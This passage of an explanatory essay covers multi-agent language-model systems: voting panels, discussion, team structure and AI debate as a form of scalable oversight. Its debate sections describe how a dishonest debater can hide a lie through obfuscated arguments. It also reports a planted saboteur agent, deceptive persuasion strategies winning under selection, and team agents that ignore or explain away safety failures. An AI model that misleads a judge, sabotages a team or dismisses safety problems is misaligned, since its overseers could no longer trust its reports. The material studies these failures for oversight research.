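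The form of the answers explains the rest. The correlation $r$ measures whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. In competition maths, a wrong answer can be almost any number, so wrong answers vary and even a few correct ones stand out. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on none of the 30 competition problems in the table, 3% of the science questions, and 14% of a set of ten-option exam questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but only 70% of the time on the exam questions.

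Wrong answers coincide much more often on multiple-choice questions. On one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such figures depend on how attractive the wrong options are, so they are hard to compare across tests.

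In the earlier example with four components, B and C outvoted A and had a 63% chance of being right, assuming independent errors. If two wrong agents pick the same component 60% of the time, B and C's chance falls to 48%, the same as A's. If B and C also tended, even slightly, to be wrong on the same outages, A would be more likely to be right.

"Is this release safe?" is a yes-or-no question, so a panel that answers it is in Kohli's situation. Asking each agent to name the specific fault it expects, including the function and the input that triggers it, would probably help. Two agents that name the same obscure fault give much better evidence than two that say "unsafe". This doesn't help when agents agree that the release is safe, because agents that find nothing wrong have nothing specific to agree on.

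Agreement between several runs of one model is even weaker evidence. In Liu's data, the errors of repeated runs had a correlation of 0.68. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 runs of each graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Choosing the panel

The most accurate agents may not make the best panel if they share errors. Three agents that are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes are right 80% of the time as a group. Three agents that are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently reach 84% by majority vote.

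Turkmen and colleagues calculated how far adding similar agents can go. In their model, an agent errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and part of the score is common to all agents, like the difficulty of the question. If every agent has accuracy $\alpha$ and the hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, the error rate of even an infinitely large panel can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

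where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a set of medical questions they measured an average $\rho$ of 0.55. With that value, a panel of agents like B would be wrong at least 24% of the time, however large it was. No number of them could match A's 10% unless $\rho$ was below about 0.17, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.1.

Turkmen and colleagues then built panels one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers added the most information about the correct answer to what the panel already provided. On the medical questions, their five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI, and their errors overlapped strongly. Turkmen and colleagues' method chose two of these and one model from each of three other companies, including a model that was right only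 73% of the time. A rival method that penalised any similarity in the answers added models with accuracies of 66% and 67%, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. A new member therefore needs to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the existing members.

The gain of 0.7 points is small, and the company name is a poor guide to which models make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although four of the other eight judges were less accurate than Gemini. A designer can find such cases by recording which test questions each agent gets wrong and recalculating the panel's accuracy without each member in turn. For agents that read documents, a list of what each one had in its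 context takes less work to compile and may be just as informative. Giving C a different set of documents from B could improve the panel more than running C on a different model.

### Examining the step where the agents part

Kohli's pessimism about weighting applies to methods that use only the votes. An arbiter that also uses the agents' reasons has more information. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose between the answers of three small models, using features such as the similarity of the answers and scores for the reasoning. The program beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6, though the test used only 200 questions from each of four benchmarks.

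Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, direct the arbiter to the exact point of disagreement:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree. Agents share a branch for as long as they reason alike.
3. Wherever the tree forks, an auditing model reads the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch.
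4. The auditor picks the better-supported branch and moves on to the next fork, until one answer remains.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on disputes with known answers. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so that the auditor couldn't just learn to follow the majority. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the method was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote.

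The most relevant cases for agent A are those where a minority is right and the majority is wrong, so a majority vote always fails. In such cases on school maths problems, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the complete solutions and 35% for a model that solved the problem again. On harder competition problems the auditor reached 82%, but that is probably 9 cases out of 11. Auditing also used fewer tokens, 973 per problem against 1,762 for judging complete solutions, because the auditor doesn't reread the steps the agents share.

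An auditor can also overrule a majority that was right. On the school problems, this happened in 2.7% of the cases where the majority was right. Among cases where either the majority or a minority has the right answer, the audit therefore beats a vote if the minority is right more than about 4% of the time. For the competition problems, the threshold is about 9%.

All the models in these experiments were small, and the gain on the school problems shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest of them. The method can't help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. It also assumes that the written steps are the real basis for the answer.

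In the release dispute, the tree would fork at the claim about the file format. B, C and D write that nobody uses the format and cite the document, while A writes that customers do and cites the logs. An auditor can see from these sentences what the dispute is about, but it needs to look at the logs to find out who is right.

### Running a test, fetching a record or asking a person

If the agents disagree about something that a record already shows, the system should fetch the record. Here, a program or a neutral agent should search the recent logs for requests in the old format, because a summary written by A would only repeat A's side. If the format appears, B, C and D can correct their verdicts, and A needs no extra authority.

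If the disagreement is about how the software will behave, a test is better. The arbiter should first establish what result each side expects, since a test that both sides expect the change to pass can't settle the dispute. Comparing outputs also works for rival versions of code. Liu had several models write the same program and ran the versions on the same inputs. When all versions gave identical outputs, the programs passed separate tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the outputs differed.

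A passed test may still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose replaying recent traffic exposes 80% of unsafe changes and never raises a false alarm. With B, C and D counting as one vote, the change is 79% likely to be unsafe before the test. If it passes, the odds that it is unsafe fall from 3.86 to $3.86 \times 0.2 = 0.77$, or a 44% chance. This is still far above the 11% limit for shipping when an outage is eight times as bad as a delay.

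The same costs indicate how much a check is worth. If the change is unsafe with probability $p$, shipping it has an expected cost of $8p$ and holding it costs $1-p$. A check that always gives the right answer saves the smaller of the two:

| Probability that the change is unsafe | Best decision without a check | Most that a check is worth, in delays |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Ship | 0.32 |
| 11% | Either | 0.89 |
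| 41% | Hold | 0.59 |
| 79% | Hold | 0.21 |

A check is most useful when the probability is close to the threshold for shipping, rather than when the votes are most evenly split. Searching the logs takes minutes, so it is worthwhile in every row. A day of engineering work might be worthwhile only in the middle two rows.

Disagreement is a convenient trigger for further checks. Liu had two models answer first and called in the other two only if they disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of 4. But checking only when models disagree never catches errors that the first two models share. In Kohli's study, sending every split vote to a person would have required human review of 681 of the 1,000 items and still missed 29 of the panel's 280 errors, because the panel was unanimous on them. Designers should therefore also check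 a random sample of unanimous verdicts, and a larger sample where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

Some systems respond to a disagreement by switching to a safe state, without trying to work out which side is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a similar mismatch disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps, and the crew could land safely without it. Holding a release works the same way, provided that waiting is safe. Waiting isn't safe if the release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using.

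A person should decide when no record or test can settle the question in time, or when the dispute is only about how much risk to accept. The person needs the disputed claim and the evidence on each side, in this case the document with its date and the relevant log lines. The three-to-one vote is better left out, at least at first, because it would make one outdated document look like three independent opinions.

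## What happens when agents discuss before they decide

A designer may hope to avoid the work of fetching a record or calling an engineer by letting the agents talk first. A could describe what it found in the logs, B, C and D could question it, and all four could then vote. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", although there is no judge and no agent has to defend a side. For the discussion to help, A has to mention the decisive log lines, and the others have to change their verdicts because of them. In experiments, language models often fail at both of these steps.

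### Teams with one expert

Pappu and colleagues borrowed three exercises from research on human groups. In two of them, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position.

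Each team had four agents, either all running Claude 3.5 Haiku, all running GPT-4o-mini, or two running each. One agent, the expert, received the information behind the correct ranking. Each agent first made a ranking alone and then shared it with the team. After four rounds of discussion, each agent gave a final ranking, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. Some teams didn't know who the expert was. Others were told who it was and instructed to start from its complete ranking and avoid averaging.

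This design separately measures how much performance teams lose by failing to identify the expert and by failing to use it. The first loss is the gap between teams that knew which member was the expert and teams that didn't. The second is any remaining gap between the informed teams and the expert alone.

| Average error | Expert not named | Expert named | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
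| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

On the survival tasks, telling the agents which of them was the expert made almost no difference, so nearly the whole gap comes from failing to use the expert's knowledge. On the third task, telling them removed 1.6 points of the 3.6-point gap, so failing to identify the expert and failing to use its knowledge mattered about equally.

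Teams did worse than their expert because they included agents that knew less, not because the agents talked. When all four agents had the expert's information, their errors on the three tasks were 16.2, 19.1 and 1.8, about the same as one expert's. When the added agents knew less, larger teams fell further behind their expert on every task, across teams of two, four and eight.

This is partly because the expert has only one of the four final votes. Even if it never changes its ranking, it loses unless other agents adopt that ranking. A designer who has measured the agents' competence can instead weight the final votes by competence.

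Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the behaviour in each turn of about 30 conversations per task. The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlated with the team's shortfall against its expert. A positive number means that teams showing more of the behaviour tended to fall further short.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
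| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Neither the Lost at Sea figures nor the −0.27 is statistically significant. The other figures are consistent with teams splitting the difference. In one Moon conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called this a valid point and proposed eighth place as a compromise. No argument supports eighth place, because the heater belongs lower if the expert's reason is good and may belong much higher if it is bad.

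The correlations don't prove that compromising caused the errors, because teams that start further from the expert's answer have more to compromise about and also further to go to match it. But better instructions did help. On the Moon task, a program that searched for more effective wording cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The wording it found was an instruction to copy the expert's ranking almost without exception. A designer who wants agents to defer that much could skip the discussion and use the expert's own answer, which had an error of 13.6.

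### What the 41% gap measures

Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored 6.3% to 41.1% below an upper bound, which is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly, not the best model's score. The paper's conclusion wrongly attributes these figures to teams that knew who the expert was. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the bound was 47.5% and the team scored 28%, a gap of $(47.5 - 28)/47.5 = 41\%$.

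| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |
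| Average | 55% | 61% | 68% | 64% | 74% |

Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and fell only 4% to 24% short of the upper bound. So the claim that teams hold experts back needs qualifying here.

However, these teams had help that no real team would have. The researchers used the answer key to choose the "expert" for each question, so the expert was a model that had got the question right, if any had. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the instruction stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. A's record shows only that A is usually right, so naming A would help less than the table suggests. The results are more useful as evidence that teams fail to use an expert even when they are told who it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, the teams were told whom to follow on every question and still scored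 36%, although at least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions.

The teams that didn't know which model was the expert are closer to how a real system would work. They scored about 6 points higher on average than a vote without discussion, so the weaker models learned something from the stronger ones. But they scored 3 points lower on average than the best single model, mostly because of MATH-500, and used at least four times as many agents. A designer who had tested the models would have gotten better results by running the best one alone.

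All these models are now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the newest model on the benchmark teams, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. In Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts, groups running Mythos 5 did far better than groups running other models, so current teams may use their experts better than the teams in these studies did.

### Protection against a saboteur

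Averaging can also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the team's result. These teams did hardly any worse than teams without a saboteur. The test had only three runs per condition and no expert on the team, so it doesn't show whether a team could resist a saboteur while following an expert.

A numerical example shows why the two are hard to combine. Suppose the agents estimate how many customers still use the old file format. A reports 400 from the logs, B, C and D each guess 0, and the group takes the average, 100. The group is off by 300 if A is right, but if A made the number up and the truth is 0, it is off by 100 instead of 400. Compared with trusting A, averaging adds 300 to the error when A is honest and removes 300 when A lies. It therefore lowers the average error only if A lies more than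 half the time, and an agent that unreliable shouldn't be on the team. Checking the logs would protect the group without wasting A's information.

### Right answers that discussion turns wrong

A discussion can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Let $p$ be the group's accuracy beforehand, $c$ the share of wrong verdicts that discussion corrects, and $s$ the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Discussion raises accuracy only if $(1-p)\,c > p\,s$, or

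$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a group starts at 60% accuracy, discussion helps only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The weighted vote of A, B, C and D is right 91% of the time, so for that group the ratio must exceed 10. The more accurate the agents are at the start, the more likely discussion is to lower their accuracy.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) measured how discussion affects the accuracy of groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered alone, then read each other's reasoning and updated their answers. Across ten combinations of models and three benchmarks, the majority vote was less accurate after discussion in 21 of 30 cases. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points. On school maths, average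 accuracy hardly changed.

Groups in which most agents were weak did especially badly. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on the MMLU exam questions. When it was grouped with two Mistral agents, the majority answer was right 65.8% of the time before discussion and 58.8% after. Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right.

In one case, the question was how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on even numbers twice in a row. GPT-4o-mini first answered 25 percentage points, which is correct. After reading the other agents' answers, it reasoned as if the first even number rolled could not come up again, and changed its answer to 33.

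Wynn and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them too agreeable, and Pappu and colleagues suspect something similar, but neither team tested this by comparing models before and after such training. The instructions may also have contributed, since Wynn and colleagues asked each agent to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. A designer can instead ask the agent to keep its answer unless it can name the step that was wrong.

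### How much of the gain comes from voting

A system that discusses and then votes can beat a single agent even if the discussion adds nothing. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion.

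| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Best form of discussion, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

For Qwen, almost all the difference between the last two columns comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two methods averaged about the same, so for most questions the discussion wasted tokens but didn't lower accuracy.

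Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds ten balls, seven of them for the right answer, so the agent answers correctly 70% of the time. In each round it hears five answers, its own included, and adds a ball for each. If all five agents are alike, 3.5 of the new balls are right on average, and the expected share of right balls becomes

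$$\frac{7 + 5 \times 0.7}{10 + 5} = 0.7.$$

On average, discussion does not improve an agent's beliefs. Choi and colleagues prove that beliefs in their model are a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Measured accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

If A has an urn with nine right balls out of ten, and B, C and D have urns with seven out of ten, then by the same arithmetic A's expected accuracy after one round is $(9 + 0.9 + 3 \times 0.7)/14 = 86\%$, down from 90%. The others' rises from 70% to 71%, and the average over the four agents stays at 75%. Because all four have now heard the same answers, their mistakes overlap more when they vote.

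The model assumes that agents count verdicts and ignore reasons. But B can learn more from reading the log lines that A quotes than from one extra vote. This probably explains why discussion beat voting in Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams, where some agents had information that others lacked, whereas copies of one model could learn little from each other.

Choi and colleagues also tried to protect right answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, average accuracy rose to about 83%. Without the key, they had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of two-round discussion to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. The majority rule would be a poor fit for the release dispute because it would protect B, C and D's verdict, not A's. A better substitute for the answer key is to check a single claim.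 Once a program has confirmed that customers use the old format, the system can mark that fact as settled so that agents can't reopen it later.

The rule for ending a discussion also affects the outcome. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring agreement improved results by 2.8% on tasks that mainly test knowledge, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

### Facts that only one agent holds

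In the cases so far, the expert has stated its view. Often, though, the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, because the fact looks unimportant until someone combines it with another fact.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes a task in which four agents choose where to send evacuees. The facts that all four know make two towns, one reached by a bridge and the other by a tunnel, look better than a school on a hill. One agent also knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does so alone. The other two agents know facts that together count against the tunnel. No agent knows that its information differs from the others'.

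Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks with 15 models. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 agents usually failed them when the facts were divided and succeeded when they had all the facts, so the 30.1% reflects unusually hard cases and not how often groups typically succeed. Human participants also struggled on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts.

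Longer discussion didn't solve the problem. On those three tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups peaked at 23% with 15 rounds and fell to 13% with 20. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in GPT-4.1 groups but lowered it from 89% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, so it is worth testing an appointed dissenter on each model before relying on one.

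Two changes to the procedure worked much better. In the first, each agent's opening message automatically included everything it knew. GPT-4.1 groups were then right 92.6% of the time on 18 tasks, which shows that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. The second didn't require full disclosure:

1. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
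2. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes.

With this procedure, accuracy on the same 18 tasks was 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% to 74% for two Gemini models. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on these tasks under ordinary discussion. That baseline looks too low, since the same model averaged about 34% over all 65 tasks. The improvement is probably smaller than the comparison suggests, though it would still be large.

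The earlier release example has this structure when A knows only that customers use the old format and B knows only that the change removes it. If each agent reports only what looks alarming, neither mentions what it knows.

### How the team is organised

Most of these experiments used small or old models answering short questions. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level maths questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. An organisation that first explored different approaches and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78%.

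These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, so the exact differences are uncertain. The gain probably came about because agents left to themselves settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin. Teamwork may have helped more here than in Choi and colleagues' experiments because agents can check a proof step by step and accept a good idea on its merits.

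No structure was best for every task. In another test, ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and choosing the better structure for the task was worth up to 13 points. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) similarly found that putting one agent in charge of a discussion helped only when the majority answer among the agents' first, independent answers was often wrong, the group was able to correct the mistake, and open discussion didn't already correct it.

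Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four settings, GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Raising one agent's reasoning effort is therefore worth trying before adding more agents.

Designers may soon have little of this to decide. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected people to design agent teams much as they design companies, but now thinks that models can learn to organise their own. Lattimer and colleagues found that structure still made a difference for a recent model, although a model might learn to pick the right structure. But an AI system that organises its own team also chooses who decides, which is the strongest form of authority, so designers should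 at least fix in advance who decides.

Teams also need to assign responsibility explicitly. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams checked less often for safety failures in the whole system than agents working alone, and more often ignored or explained away the problems they found. Group chat and mutual criticism didn't reliably fix this, but making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system did, as did having a coordinator publish a written safety specification. The problem wasn't clearly smaller in more capable models. In the release example, A could have the explicit duty to report anything in the logs that the change might break, and its vote wouldn't need more weight.

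### Running the discussion

For the software release, these results suggest the following order:

1. Each agent records a verdict, a probability and the specific fault it expects, before it sees any other answer.
2. A program shares the evidence that only some agents have, such as the relevant log lines and the compatibility document with its date. It doesn't share the verdicts yet.
3. The system names A and gives the reason: A has read the logs and was right on 90% of past questions of this kind. If nobody has tested A on security, the system states that as well. A bare title such as "expert" gives the others nothing to check, and agents also follow false titles.
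4. The agents discuss the faults they expect. An agent that changes its verdict must cite the evidence that changed it. If its only reason is that the others disagree, its first verdict stands.
5. A weighted vote or an arbiter decides.

The weights in the last step have to come from past cases that went through the same procedure. Once B, C and D have read the log lines, A is no longer much better informed, so its old weight of 2.20 against their 0.85 is out of date. The agents' errors will also overlap more than before.

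Keeping the agents' first verdicts lets the designer see what the discussion changed. The designer can use past releases with known answers to compare A alone, a weighted vote on the first verdicts, the verdict after discussion, and a single agent that received all the evidence. The first two need no extra runs because they use verdicts already recorded. If the discussion does no better than A alone, the designer can drop it and have B, C and D send A whatever they found in the code.

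## Debate before a judge who knows less

In a discussion, the agents decide among themselves, but often the decision belongs to someone who knows less than they do, such as an engineer who must approve the release but hasn't read the code or the logs. The engineer could question A and then decide. Researchers call this *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before a less informed *judge*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position, and that many errors in earlier consultancy experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate* gives A an opponent, which has a reason to bring up whatever A leaves out.

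### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but the same procedure can settle a single dispute:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each states its answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
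5. One agent's win is the other's loss.

In this kind of debate, neither an agent's record nor its access to the logs gives it authority. An answer wins if the opponent can't find a flaw in it that the judge recognises as one.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing more to say, even if the judge feels certain sooner.

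A debate can be short even if the full argument is long, because the agents only need to follow the one branch they disagree about. Suppose agent A reports 400 requests in the old file format in a log of a million lines, and an opponent with the same log says there were none. A states how many of the 400 fall in each half of the log, and the opponent says which count is false. A then splits that half the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single line, which the judge reads. A program could count these requests faster, but the method also works where no program can do the counting, as long as the judge can settle the last step.

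Complexity theory gives an idea of how much the opponent adds. Let $H$ be a check that the judge can carry out in a reasonable time on a question $q$. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form on the left, and with an opponent, questions of the form on the right:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

On the left, some argument $x$ has to pass the check. On the right, $x$ must still pass after every possible reply $y$. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. This result assumes that the debaters always find the best argument and the judge never misapplies the check, so it describes the most that debate could achieve.

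In Irving and colleagues' only experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest one won 74.4% of the time. A designer should therefore make each agent commit to a specific answer before the debate starts.

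For the release, the procedure requires that the judge be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. As Irving and colleagues put it, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. The debaters must also be about equally capable, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. B hasn't read the logs, so a debate between A and B now would be little better than consultancy. The designer has to give B the logs or let another agent that has them challenge A.

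Debate is also meant to catch lies rather than honest mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate moral and other contentious questions and found them more persuasive when they defended a view they already held. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap, but an agent that sincerely believes something false doesn't have that handicap. If B trusts the outdated compatibility document, it will argue that the release is safe as convincingly as if it were right, and only the opponent's evidence can correct it.

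### Arguments too long to check

Following one branch works only if the honest debater knows which branch contains the flaw. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, Beth Barnes described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can tell which.

The standard example uses a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The honest debater can only guess which one, and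 the dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After three rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed correctly every time is one in a thousand.

One response is to require the full argument in writing, with every step open to inspection, but that gives up the brevity that makes debate useful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what the honest debater has to do:

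1. The *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability for each subclaim. It doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the error and loses when it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the example, the estimator says that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one range does contain one. The claim that the number is prime is then certainly false. To win anything back, the prover has to beat one of the 90% figures. If it picks a range blindly and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

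$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The prover created the confusion but can't profit from it, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

However, an estimator could use the same trick against a true claim. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, the estimator can grant each of them 90%, insist that one is false without saying which, and so reject the conclusion. Each probability is off by only ten points, so the honest prover gains little by exposing them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*. Roughly, if each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

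$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$. The claim that most studies support a drug has $\rho = 4$ when two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

If no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the claim even when it is true. When the claim is that a release is safe, wrongly rejecting it does less harm than wrongly accepting it. The stability condition also gives A a reason to support a safe release with overlapping tests, which can withstand doubts about any one of them, instead of a chain of ten steps that must all hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that a code reviewer who can't find a bug can often still say where one is likely and ask for tests there.

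The guarantee also covers only the average reward in training, not the verdict in each debate. The bound on the estimator's computing effort grows with the number of subclaims $q$ by a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, and they leave tests with language models to others. For a designer, the most useful idea is probably that a critic's report of an error can count even if the critic can't say where the error is.

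### Hidden evidence and greater skill

A debater's advantage over the judge, like A's advantage over B, can come from evidence or from skill. Debaters can help a judge that lacks evidence just by showing it the decisive lines. A judge that lacks skill may already have those lines and need help understanding what follows from them. Few AI systems reasoned better than people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate with hidden evidence, which they called replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

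*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge knew to trust only those.

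| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate, so persuasive skill helped the judge only when the other side had it too. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also found that debating strategies with higher win rates led to more accurate verdicts. But in one of the paper's runs, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection, so this relationship may not hold under stronger pressure to win.

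An AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story and 76% with a debate. A judge that can read the evidence should do that first.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of advantage on nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the comparison favored debate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but only slightly better or no better when nothing was hidden.

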